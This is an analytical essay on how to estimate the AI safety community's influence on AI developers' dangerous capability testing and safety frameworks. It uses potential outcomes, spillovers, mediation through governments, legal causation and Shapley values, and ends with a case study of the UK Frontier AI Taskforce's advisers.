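# Measuring the AI safety community's influence on AI developers when no developer was left uninfluenced

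## The comparison and why it needs an untreated group

The AI safety community is a network of researchers, nonprofits and funders who organised around the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Some of the practices its members argued for are now routine at large AI companies. Several developers test each major new model for abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and publish a policy on what they will do if they find one. A funder of the community's work or a historian of the industry will want to know how much of this testing the companies would have done without the community.

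One way to measure the community's influence is to compare developers that have close links to it with developers that have few. If the second group tests much less, the community's influence seems to explain the difference. The data are public and the arithmetic is easy, but the method assumes that the community did not influence the second group, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

### The community and its ties to developers

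*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes an "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It traces the community's ideas to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future matters a great deal morally) and the study of existential risk. Members meet on web forums, advise each other on careers, forecast the arrival of powerful AI, write safety research and run prize competitions. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker attached to a cryptocurrency exchange, gave the community a large sum. The community continued after the exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved.

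Someone can work on AI safety without belonging to the AI safety community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "AI safety" for the whole effort to prevent harm from AI systems over their lifecycle, including technical standards and the EU's AI Act. An engineer can spend a career on that work without meeting the people Ahmed and colleagues studied. So the existence of a safety team at a company is not, on its own, evidence that the community influenced the company.

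A tie is a direct link between a developer and the community: a founder or employee who came from it, a funder who belongs to it, or an outside evaluator from it who helps test the models. Ties vary in degree and the community's boundary is unclear, because its members are scattered through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, as Ahmed and colleagues found. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), for example, collected papers on AI safety using a list of organisations that includes Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta as well as nonprofits like the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic is both a developer the community influenced and a part of the community that influences others. The comparison has to treat it as a developer that was influenced, because its testing is part of what needs explaining, but it also passes ideas on to its competitors.

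### Tests and frameworks

Dangerous capability testing means testing a model for abilities that could enable severe harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, prioritizes biological and chemical weapons, offensive hacking, AI that improves itself, and signs of deception or misaligned goals.

The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks the sort of question that comes up when a virology experiment goes wrong, and evaluators compare the model's score with that of human experts. The test measures practical knowledge. A high score does not show that anyone could carry out an attack from start to finish, so developers add other tests. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic also checked whether the model could help get DNA orders past the screening meant to catch dangerous ones, and had nine biology experts and two chemistry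 experts probe it for help with known weapons.

A test result changes little unless the developer has decided beforehand how to respond to it. Developers record these decisions in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how they test for severe risks and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses bioweapons as an example. The developer commits to testing whether a model can help with such a weapon. If it can, the developer must ensure that users cannot get that help, and that nobody can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and so get around the restrictions. If the developer cannot keep users from getting that help, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and stop developing further models with that ability until its security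 catches up.

Real frameworks are often much looser than this. METR examined twelve for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also graded twelve, and calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, triple the median. Recording only whether a company has a framework would miss most of that variation.

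METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first company policy on 19 September of that year. In the announcement, it thanked ARC Evals for its help with the evaluations and credited it with originating the broader framework that inspired Anthropic's own. ARC Evals published its general statement a week later, on 26 September, so Anthropic published first even though the idea came from ARC Evals. METR credited much of the content to Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, and some of the framing to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy.

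This is about as clear a paper trail as one could hope for on one policy at one company, but it shows only where the idea came from. Somebody outside the community might have proposed much the same thing a year later. The tests also have a partly separate history from the frameworks. When ARC Evals wrote its statement, several companies had already promised, in a White House announcement, to evaluate their systems for self-replication.

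### The tempting comparison

The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. For the sake of argument, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind form the strongly tied group and the other six form the weakly tied group, though xAI's placement is especially debatable. The last column follows METR's list of December 2025.

| Developer | Ties (assumed) | Biological tests reported | Cyber tests reported | Framework published by December 2025 |
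|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | Weak | No details | One public benchmark, outside any risk assessment | No |
| DeepSeek | Weak | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Weak | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
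| Mistral | Weak | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |

All three strongly tied developers report both kinds of test, compared with two of the six weakly tied ones. This does not show that about a third of developers would test for dangerous capabilities without the community, or that the community accounts for the rest, because the community influenced the weakly tied developers too.

Some of the problems with this comparison are ordinary data problems. "Not mentioned" describes what a company published, and the Future of Life Institute itself warns that outsiders struggle to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the Institute's survey, which might have filled some of the gaps. A yes in the table also covers very different amounts of work. OpenAI's biological testing of GPT-5.5 included seven in-house evaluations plus outside evaluators,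 while the Institute, in its advice to xAI, criticizes "gaping holes" in that company's tests. The Institute is also a nonprofit devoted to large-scale risk, so it belongs to the AI safety community on any sensible definition. That doesn't make its table wrong, but it means the community chose which practices to count.

The worse problem is that the rows for Meta and xAI may not show what companies do without the community's influence, as the quick reading assumes they do. xAI used text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Google DeepMind used the same test, and OpenAI used 350 troubleshooting questions that SecureBio had kept private. If SecureBio counts as part of the community, or is close enough to it, then some of xAI's testing came from the community too. xAI might have tested for biological risk anyway, with its own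 questions, but the table can't show whether it would have.

### One practice in each of two worlds

Statisticians handle questions like this with potential outcomes. A developer's potential outcomes are its practice in the actual world and its practice in the no-community world, the imagined history in which the AI safety community never existed or never acted. The community's effect on the developer is the difference between the two. Meta, for example, tested its Muse Spark model for biological and cyber risks in the actual world. It is meaningful to ask what Meta would have done in the no-community world, but nobody can observe the answer. For Anthropic, the question may not even be well defined, because the company might not have existed without the community.

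Nobody can observe what OpenAI's testing would have been like without the AI safety community. Researchers can instead use an untreated group, one that the community did not influence, to estimate it. For example, they could observe the testing practice of a similar company that the community never influenced. This works only if the company resembles OpenAI in everything else that affects testing and the community really did not influence it.

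The second condition follows from what statisticians call the no-interference assumption, that one unit's treatment does not change another unit's outcome. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, credit David Cox with formalising it in 1958 and Donald Rubin with building it, in 1974 and 1980, into what is now the standard set-up for causal comparisons. Here the treatment is a strong tie to the community and the outcome is a developer's testing. Under the assumption, Meta's testing does not depend on whether ARC Evals advises Anthropic. If Meta has no ties of its own, its actual practice is the same as its practice would be without the community, so the otherwise unobservable half of the data can be observed.

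Many treatments break the assumption. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of fertilizer that washes from one plot into the next and a voter who hears an appeal and repeats it to friends. It also discusses an experiment in Kenya, in which researchers chose villages at random and gave about 400 dollars to half of the households in each. Three years later, the recipients consumed 235 dollars a month on average, and their neighbours who got nothing consumed 188. Researchers who studied only those villages might have attributed the whole 47-dollar gap to the money. But this experiment also included villages where nobody received anything, and households there consumed 217 dollars a month. The recipients were only 18 dollars ahead of those households, and the other 29 dollars of the gap reflected their neighbours having ended up worse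 off.

The AI comparison lacks, or may lack, an equivalent of the villages without any recipients. In Kenya, the spillover harmed non-recipients and made the gap between them and recipients too wide. In the AI comparison, a spillover that led weakly tied developers to test more would make the gap too narrow.

### An idea meant to spread

Frontier safety frameworks were meant to spread between developers, whereas the spillover in Kenya was a side effect. An evaluator who assumes no interference between developers is therefore assuming that the community failed at one of its main aims. ARC Evals wrote in 2023 that "widespread adoption" of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top" among competitors, and in *Responsible Capability Scaling* it said that it would like every frontier developer to have one. Anthropic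 (2026) said that the policy was partly meant to encourage other companies to adopt similar policies and to inform AI laws. On the page *Published company policies*, METR still provides example drafts, including one for developers that have not reached the frontier, and offers to talk to any frontier lab that is considering a policy. Celli and colleagues point out that many public policies are likewise designed to spill over, and that an evaluation which ignores this can mislead.

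The record suggests it did not fail completely. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, counts eleven companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic. They include Amazon, NVIDIA, South Korea's Naver and the United Arab Emirates' G42, and few people would call these four strongly tied. Many of the frameworks came after companies pledged at the May 2024 Seoul summit to write them, and the summit is one of several routes by which the idea could have spread.

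Anthropic goes further and claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar policies within a few months. The timing fits, but ARC Evals was advising several parties in 2023, and both companies could have drawn on the same advice without Anthropic's encouragement. If the claim is right, Anthropic's influence is another kind of interference, between developers that all have strong ties. The comparison would then be distorted for developers with strong ties too, because OpenAI's practice would depend on Anthropic's ties as well as its own.

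### Contamination and selection

Contamination occurs when the influence under study reaches developers that the comparison treats as uninfluenced. It is easy to confuse with selection, where the two groups differed to begin with. A company with cautious founders may both seek out the community and test its models, and it might have tested them without any contact with the community. DeepSeek had no model among the top ten when the Future of Life Institute chose its companies in April 2026, and a developer behind the frontier has less reason to look for dangerous abilities. DeepSeek also works in a country where, according to the Institute, no binding national rule explicitly deals with frontier risks. Differences like these would create a gap in testing between the groups even if the community had never existed.

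Selection and contamination also need different remedies. If a funder could decide by lottery which developers got advisers and staff from the community, selection would disappear on average, but contamination would remain because the developers that lost could still read the winners' policies and copy them. Celli and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Michael Sobel showing that when units interfere with one another, a simple difference between group averages mixes direct effects with spillovers, even in a randomised experiment.

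Similar behaviour in both groups also doesn't prove contamination. Aronow and colleagues warn that a common cause can make two units' outcomes move together even when neither affects the other. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and a company with no interest in the community's ideas could have started testing for hacking ability after reading about that in the news.

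Reducing selection tends to make contamination worse. Meta is the natural match for Google DeepMind because both are part of very large American technology companies and build models near the frontier. For the same reasons, Meta faces many of the same regulators, hires from the same pool of researchers and has staff who read the same policies, so it is a poor choice for an uninfluenced company. Mistral and DeepSeek may have been influenced less, but they differ from Google DeepMind in country, budget and distance from the frontier, and any of these differences could explain why their model documentation mentions no such tests.

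## Deciding whether influence through governments counts

Suppose a researcher from the AI safety community persuades a government that AI models might help someone build a biological weapon. The government asks Meta to test for this, and Meta does. Should the community, which has few direct ties to Meta, get credit for the tests? That depends partly on whether the government would have asked anyway, and partly on what decision the estimate of the community's influence is for.

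The choice also affects what counts as contamination. If the aim is to measure everything the community changed, the government's request contaminates the comparison between strongly and weakly tied developers. It does not contaminate a comparison meant only to measure what community members add inside companies while governments make the same requests of everyone, because in that comparison Meta should be under the same government pressure as Anthropic.

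### What the estimate is for

A grant-maker rewarding past work, or a historian describing it, needs to know how much testing the community brought about by any route. A funder considering paying for more evaluators and safety staff at companies needs to know how much difference they would make, given the laws and government institutes that will exist while they work. A funder considering more policy work needs to know how much the community can influence governments, and how much governments then influence developers.

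These numbers can differ a lot. A community that achieved everything through one law would deserve plenty of credit for the past, but its record would give a funder no reason to hire another evaluator. Past results are also an imperfect guide to the next grant, which may achieve much less than the average past grant.

Medicine has the same problem. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin that also affects the disease. Doctors who want to know whether the drug helps people with their present aspirin habits need its total effect, including the effect through aspirin. Doctors deciding whether to encourage aspirin need to know how well the drug works with and without it. A manufacturer that hopes to remove the side effect needs to know how patients would do if they took the drug but only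 as much aspirin as they would without the drug. Funders face roughly the same questions about the community, which corresponds to the drug, and governments, which correspond to the aspirin.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The community's influence can be drawn as a diagram with three nodes, for the community, the government and the developer. A direct arrow from the community to the developer represents hires, advice, money and outside evaluators. A second arrow runs from the community to the government, and a third from the government to the developer. The government is called a mediator because it passes on part of the community's effect. The diagram leaves out a good deal, such as developers lobbying governments, but it is enough to define the terms.

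Let Y(c, g) be the number of developers that test for dangerous capabilities. Here c is 1 if the community acts and 0 if it doesn't, and g is the same for the government. Let G(c) be what the government would do given what the community does. Pearl's definitions, which he states as averages over a population, then become:

- The total effect is Y(1, G(1)) − Y(0, G(0)). This is the actual world minus the no-community world, with the government doing in each whatever it would do there.
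- The controlled direct effect is Y(1, g) − Y(0, g). The evaluator picks a value of g and holds the government to it in both worlds.
- The natural direct effect is Y(1, G(0)) − Y(0, G(0)). The community works with companies, but the government behaves as it would have without the community.
- The natural indirect effect is Y(0, G(1)) − Y(0, G(0)). The community does nothing at companies, but the government behaves as though the community had persuaded it.

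Suppose no developers test if neither the community nor the government acts, 2 test if only the community acts, 3 test if only the government acts, and 8 test if both act. The number is more than 2 plus 3 when both act because some developers will test only if the government gives them a reason and the community gives them usable tests.

Assume for now that the government acts only because the community persuaded it. The total effect is then 8 − 0 = 8, the natural direct effect is 2 − 0 = 2, and the natural indirect effect is 3 − 0 = 3. The direct and indirect effects add up to 5, three less than the total, because neither includes the three developers that need both the community and the government.

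Pearl proves that direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear models, where each cause contributes the same amount whatever the others do. In general, the total equals the direct effect of switching the cause on minus the indirect effect of switching it off again. In the example, if the community keeps working with companies but the government stops behaving as though persuaded, the number of developers falls from 8 to 2, a change of −6. The direct effect is 2, so the total is 2 − (−6) = 8. The total also equals the indirect effect of 3 plus the 5 developers that the community's work with companies adds when the government behaves as though persuaded.

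Later writers do not all use the same labels. According to *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015), Robins and Greenland split total effects into "pure" direct and indirect effects in 1992, and Pearl later renamed them "natural". But that paper defines the natural indirect effect with the treatment switched on, so that it and the pure direct effect do add up to the total. In the example, two evaluators using the same four numbers could therefore report a "natural indirect effect" of 6 under that paper's definition or 3 under Pearl's. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) avoids the confusion by using subscripts to show which version of each effect it means.

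The natural effects are also hard to estimate because they depend on the outcome in a mixed world, where the community acts but the government does what it would have done if the community hadn't acted, or the reverse. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* explains that even an experiment that reveals the total effect does not reveal the natural effects, because nobody observes the mixed world. Researchers can sometimes put bounds on an effect without observing every world, a method that comes up again in the section on estimating influence without an untreated group.

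### Counting everything downstream

The best argument for counting influence through governments is that the community meant to have it. Anthropic, for example, has said that it intended its scaling policy partly to inform AI laws. If a campaign group spent ten years trying to win a law and succeeded, we would still count the law among the group's results even though legislators voted for it. Excluding governments would also create perverse incentives. The community's measured impact would fall to zero if it moved all its people from companies to policy work, even if twice as many developers ran tests as a result.

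The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists a similar common-law maxim, that "no harm is too remote if intended". Someone who intentionally causes a distant harm may be responsible for it even where a careless person would not be. The maxim is about harm, but a stricter test for benefits seems odd.

In the example, this approach credits the community with influencing all 8 developers. That figure depends on the assumption that the government would otherwise have done nothing, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. The total must also include harmful influence. If the community's warnings about powerful AI convinced a government that it needed a national AI company, and that company does no testing, the resulting risk should be counted.

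### Counting only direct work

Others would exclude influence that passes through governments. A minister hears from companies, security services, academics and voters as well as from the community, can ignore all of them, and will take the blame if the policy fails. On this view, the decision to require tests is the government's own achievement, and the community should claim only its direct influence on developers.

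The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic statement of this idea. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in criminal law, quotes their rule that the "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention of a second person normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. The rule applies only if the second person intends to exploit the situation the first created and is not acting in concert with the first. The House of Lords relied on it in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where a drug user had injected himself without any pressure from the defendant, and held that the defendant had not caused him to do it.

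Honoré defended such a limit in an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation in the law*. Without it, he wrote, people would have to share their successes with everyone who had made them possible. A student's exam result would belong equally to the parent, the teacher, the doctor and whoever paid the grant. For AI, the worry is that the safety community could claim part of almost any safety policy, since some official will have read something by one of its members.

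This worry is reasonable as a point about credit but weak as an argument about causes. Glanville Williams, who championed the rule in 1989, said that it was not "a scientific theory about the universe" and accepted that researchers can study human behaviour as the product of causes. The rule exists to decide whom to punish, and a funder doesn't need to decide that to ask how many fewer developers would test if the community had never existed.

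The rule also has conditions that the community's policy work may not meet. According to the newer entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later person breaks the causal chain only if they are highly culpable and act independently of any motive that the earlier person supplied. An official who required bioweapons tests because a community researcher had explained the danger was acting on such a motive, and a minister who asks for safety tests would not normally be called highly culpable. Honoré himself noted that the law often holds people responsible for advising, encouraging or helping others, and supplying a government with reasons, staff and tests looks much like helping. However, he thought some of these relationships were only analogous to causing.

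Courts don't apply the rule evenly either. In *Blaue*, a woman who had been stabbed refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds and died. Her refusal was a considered choice, yet the court still held that the stabbing caused her death. *Novus Actus and Beyond* collects several similar cases and concludes that courts need to look at more than whether the second person acted freely.

A simpler objection is that developers also make free, deliberate and informed decisions. If a minister's choice cancels the community's credit for what follows, then so does the choice of a chief executive who listens to a community evaluator and agrees to run tests. Applied consistently, the rule would imply that the community has no influence over anybody.

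A funder of company work still needs to know the direct effect, but has to specify what the government is doing in the meantime. In the example, company work gains 2 developers if the government does nothing and 8 − 3 = 5 if it acts. Pearl describes an extreme case in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug helps only when combined with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, who would take no aspirin without the treatment, but it has a positive controlled direct effect at any dose of aspirin high enough for the drug to work. A funder who expects governments to be active over the next few years should therefore use 5, even though the natural direct effect of past work may have been only 2.

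### Counting only what governments would not have done anyway

Sceptics of the community's influence reasonably argue that governments might have acted just as soon without it. Filmmakers warned of dangerous machines decades before the community became prominent. AI models have since become capable of finding software vulnerabilities and answering hard questions about viruses, and a government with a competent security service might have noticed these capabilities unaided. If that government would have required the same tests on the same date anyway, the community changed nothing by persuading it.

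This is correct, and the total effect already includes it, because it is calculated by subtracting whatever governments would have done in the no-community world. It is a mistake to assume that they would have done nothing. In the example, let p be the probability that the government would have acted without the community. The expected number of developers testing in the no-community world is 3p, so the community's expected total effect is 8 − 3p. This is 8 if the government would certainly have done nothing, 6.5 if it had an even chance of acting, and 5 if it would certainly have acted.

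Choosing p is the hard part, and it first requires saying what the world without the community contains. The newer entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defendant who destroyed a ship's life preserver, after which a sailor drowned. Asking what would have happened "but for" the defendant's act requires imagining something in its place. Perhaps the life preserver stays on its hook, or perhaps heavy seas destroy it instead. An evaluator likewise has to imagine what the community's members would have done otherwise. They might have become ordinary machine learning researchers with no interest in policy, or some of them might have joined the security services and raised the same concerns from there. An evaluator who doesn't choose between such worlds has not really defined the effect, and different choices could easily change p by more than any new evidence would.

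A result is overdetermined when two causes are each enough to produce it. In Honoré's example, two huntsmen independently shoot and kill a third person at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so the usual "but for" test implies that neither huntsman caused the death. Hardly anyone accepts this, and the law holds both responsible. Likewise, if a community evaluator and a government each gave a developer sufficient reason to test, each would have a counterfactual effect of zero.

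Some legal theorists ask instead whether an act was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Each shot passes this test, since each was necessary to its own sufficient set. But to apply the test to developers, we would have to know what would have been sufficient to persuade them, and human decisions don't follow such reliable patterns, as the theory's critics point out in Honoré's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Zero may still be the right answer for a funder, because the developer would have tested without the community and the money could have done more elsewhere, but it is plainly wrong for a historian who wants to know who persuaded the developer.

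Pre-emption is different because one cause produces the result before the other can. In the encyclopedia's example, a fire burns down a house shortly before a second fire arrives that would have done the same. The law treats only the first fire as the cause, even though the house would have burned down without it. One legal solution is to ask whether the act made the result happen earlier than it otherwise would have.

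That remedy suits AI testing well. If community evaluators persuade a developer to start testing in March, and a law would have forced it to start in September, then counting the developers that test at the end of the year shows no effect, while counting months of testing shows six extra months. Those months matter much more if the developer released a dangerous model in June than if it released nothing. Many changes would have happened eventually without the community, so estimates of its influence should give dates wherever possible.

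### Dividing the credit

Suppose the community and the government each commission an evaluation of their own work, and that each would have acted without the other. The community's evaluator compares the 8 developers that are testing with the 3 that the government would have moved alone, and reports 5. The government's evaluator subtracts the 2 that the community would have moved alone, and reports 6. Both figures are correct, but adding them would suggest that the two parties moved 11 developers, when only 8 are testing.

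This is double counting, because each evaluator includes all three developers that needed both parties. Overdetermination causes undercounting instead. The credits of the two huntsmen add up to zero deaths, although there was one.

Sempere (2019) proposed a way round this in *Shapley values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A party's Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. The community adds 2 if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, so its share is 3.5. The government adds 3 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its share is 4.5, and the two shares sum to 8.

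Shapley values always add up to the total. Parties that contribute equally get equal shares, a party that never adds anything gets nothing, and nobody can gain credit by waiting to join last. One of Sempere's examples is the invention of calculus by Newton and Leibniz. Each would have invented it without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, but the Shapley value gives them half each. The forum's wiki entry, *Shapley values*, also recommends them as a way to avoid double counting.

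Sempere went further and argued that people should use Shapley values to decide what to do. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of good, or fund separate projects worth 10 units each. If both maximise counterfactual impact, they will choose the joint project, because it needs both of them and so each can claim all 15 units. But the separate projects would have produced 20 units in total. Each donor's Shapley value for the joint project is only 7.5, so donors who maximise Shapley value will choose the separate projects.

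Other forum users objected that this goes wrong when one donor has already committed. If the first donor's money has irrevocably gone to the joint project, the second can add 15 units by completing it or 10 by doing something else. Comparing 7.5 with 10 would lead the second donor to choose the worse option. Defenders replied that a donor who has already committed is no longer a player in the game, so a correct calculation gives the second donor the full 15. They also argued that large funders rarely move last in practice, because other funders notice their habits and adjust.

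Another objection was that Shapley values can lead too many parties to take part. Suppose three groups can each spend 2 units on an independent attempt at something worth 8 units, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. If all three try, the expected gain is 7 − 6 = 1, and each group's Shapley value is 1/3. Because that is positive, they might all go ahead. But the expected gain is 2 if only one or two of them try, so the groups would do better to agree on who should stay out. After a long exchange, one of the strongest defenders of Shapley values conceded that they were the wrong tool for such decisions.

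The critics seem right about decisions. A funder considering company work while a law is already in force should treat the law as given and use 5, because no choice the funder can make would result in 3.5. Shapley values are more useful for dividing a fixed amount of credit, such as a prize for everyone who helped bring about dangerous capability testing. Even then, they require the parties to want roughly the same thing, and a government that supports testing mainly to protect its own AI industry may not value the result as the community does. Calculating them also requires more information, because the shares in the example depend on all four numbers, and in reality anyone can observe only the 8.

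### Officials who came from the community

Deciding whether influence through governments counts is harder when people leave the community to work for a government. They may design the tests that a government asks developers to run, and the diagram doesn't show whether to place them with the community or the government. The next section looks at one example, the staffing of the UK's AI taskforce.

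Hiring people from the AI safety community doesn't alone settle whether a government's influence on developers counts as the community's. An evaluator who counts safety staff at Anthropic as a channel for the community's influence would have trouble excluding the same people once they join the civil service. But an official's power comes from the office. Developers answer the official's letters because a government sent them, and ministers can overrule the official or end the programme.

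Hart and Honoré's exception for people who act in concert gives a partial answer. If a community funder pays for the official's placement and the official keeps planning with former colleagues, the government's action is partly a joint one. Even someone who strictly holds that intervening acts break the chain of causation should then count some of it as the community's influence. If the official left the community years ago and now disagrees with it, the exception barely applies. Most real cases probably fall in between, and outsiders rarely know enough to say where.

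The total effect depends on who would have held the official's post in the no-community world and what that person would have done, not on the sorting. The government would still have filled the post, perhaps with a capable civil servant who would have written similar tests six months later, or perhaps with someone who cared mainly about copyright.

The sorting matters a great deal for shares of credit. Suppose that in the example the government can act only if both the official and the rest of the government take part. With three players, the Shapley values are 3 for the community outside government, 2.5 for the official and 2.5 for the rest of the government. The community's share is 5.5 if the official belongs to it and 3 if not, although 8 developers are testing either way. Sempere found the same sensitivity in an invented vaccination campaign, where a charity's reminders led an extra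 500,000 people to get vaccinated by a state. The charity's share was 250,000 people when he treated the government as one player, but about 45,000 when he split it into ten necessary agencies.

The most practical course is to count such officials as part of the government, since their authority comes from it, and to treat the community's effect on who was appointed as part of its indirect influence. An estimate of direct effects or shares should also give the figure with these officials counted as part of the community. If the two figures are far apart, readers need to know that the result depends on how the evaluator classified a few people.

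### Stating which quantity an estimate reports

The example yields a different answer for almost every question:

| Quantity | Calculation | Developers | Decision it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect, if the government would otherwise have done nothing | 8 − 0 | 8 | Crediting past work |
| Total effect, if the government would have acted anyway | 8 − 3 | 5 | Crediting past work |
| Direct effect while the government does nothing | 2 − 0 | 2 | Funding company work where governments are inactive |
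| Direct effect while the government acts | 8 − 3 | 5 | Funding company work where governments are active |
| Effect of government action while company work continues | 8 − 2 | 6 | Funding policy work |
| Shapley share | Average of 2 and 5 | 3.5 | Dividing a fixed reward |

A funder of policy work still has to multiply the 6 by how much a grant raises the probability of government action. If a grant raises it from 60% to 70%, it gains 0.6 of a developer on average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the grant's cost.

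Writers could prevent most of the confusion by naming the two worlds they are comparing and stating what governments do in each. "The community moved five developers" does neither. A better version is "Five more developers run these tests than would have done so if the community had never existed and governments had acted as they did", because readers can then argue about whether governments would have acted. Anyone who reports a share of credit should say that it is a share and list the parties it is divided among. Nobody should add the community's counterfactual effect to a government's, even if both have been estimated carefully.

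## Tracing influence through summits and government safety institutes

In May 2024 Meta promised the British and South Korean governments that it would publish a framework for managing severe risks. Anyone who credits the AI safety community with that promise has to show both that the community changed what governments did and that governments changed what developers did. If either is false, the community did not influence developers by this route, however good the evidence for the other.

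Uncertainty about the two links compounds. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 60% chance that governments would never have asked for frameworks without the community, and a 50% chance that a particular developer wrote its framework because governments asked. If the two judgements are independent, there is only a 30% chance that the community caused that framework through governments.

Community members' names on a government's staff list show that they had access. An idea that appears in a community document and later in an official one is stronger evidence, because it shows what they contributed. Neither shows what officials would have done without the community.

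### Who advised the UK taskforce

Britain is the best place to start, because other governments copied it. In April 2023 it announced a taskforce on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), as Araujo, Fort and Guest recount in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, to chair it. By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) listed its advisers, its researchers' backgrounds and its partners.

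| Role | From the AI safety community | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | Paul Christiano | The director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), a deputy national security adviser, the chief scientific adviser for national security, a senior doctor, the technology investor Matt Clifford |
| Researchers' earlier employers | Redwood Research, Center for AI Safety, Center for Human-Compatible AI | DeepMind, Microsoft |
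| Partner organisations | ARC Evals, Redwood Research, Center for AI Safety | Trail of Bits, Collective Intelligence Project, RAND |

The board's seventh member, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, could go in either column, and so could RAND, a large American think tank.

Christiano's seat matters more than its being one of seven suggests, because the government was taking advice from the people who were writing down the idea of responsible scaling policies. The taskforce published its report on 7 September 2023, 19 days before ARC Evals published its general case for these policies, much of which came from Christiano. ARC Evals had also tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to replicate themselves and survive without human help, and the taskforce hired it to look at risks "just beyond the frontier" before the autumn's summit.

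The taskforce also drew on expertise from outside the AI safety community. Three of its seven advisers held national security posts, and GCHQ did not need the community's help to recognize the danger of automated hacking. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, was to study how AI changes cyber risk. Heidy Khlaaf, who led that work, had previously run the safety evaluation of OpenAI's coding model Codex. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs ways to govern new technology, lent the taskforce both its founders to develop "social evaluations". The community's contribution is therefore easier to see in tests for self-replication, where ARC Evals had the experience, than in tests for hacking, where the government had several other sources of expertise.

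The government was short of AI researchers, though. Hogarth wrote that when he arrived, his department employed only one with experience of frontier AI, who had paused a PhD to take the job. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of such experience combined. Without the AI safety community, the taskforce would have had to recruit more heavily from the companies it meant to test, or start more slowly. Either would have changed the tests, but it's hard to say by how much, since some of the same researchers might have been available anyway.

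None of this put the community in charge of the taskforce, which sat inside a government department. The department's ministers answered to Parliament for the taskforce, and Hogarth reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

### The critics in London and Washington

Some journalists thought the community had far too much influence. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* describes Christiano as an evangelist for effective altruism who had advised Open Philanthropy. It also reports that David Krueger, an academic helping the taskforce plan its research, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist organisations. It accuses the taskforce of neglecting the harms of present-day AI in favour of speculative ones.

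The article is at least as suspicious of industry as it is of effective altruists. Clifford, the board's vice chair, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind, and Bengio's research institute had received $10 million from Google over several years. A reader could conclude from the article that either effective altruists or Google captured the taskforce. Its evidence is about financial and personal ties, and it does not identify a decision that would have gone differently with other people on the board.

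Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), the fullest account of the community's role there, found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That April, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott circulated a proposal to license advanced AI, by his account to about 40 congressional staff. In September, the UK taskforce named him as a collaborator.

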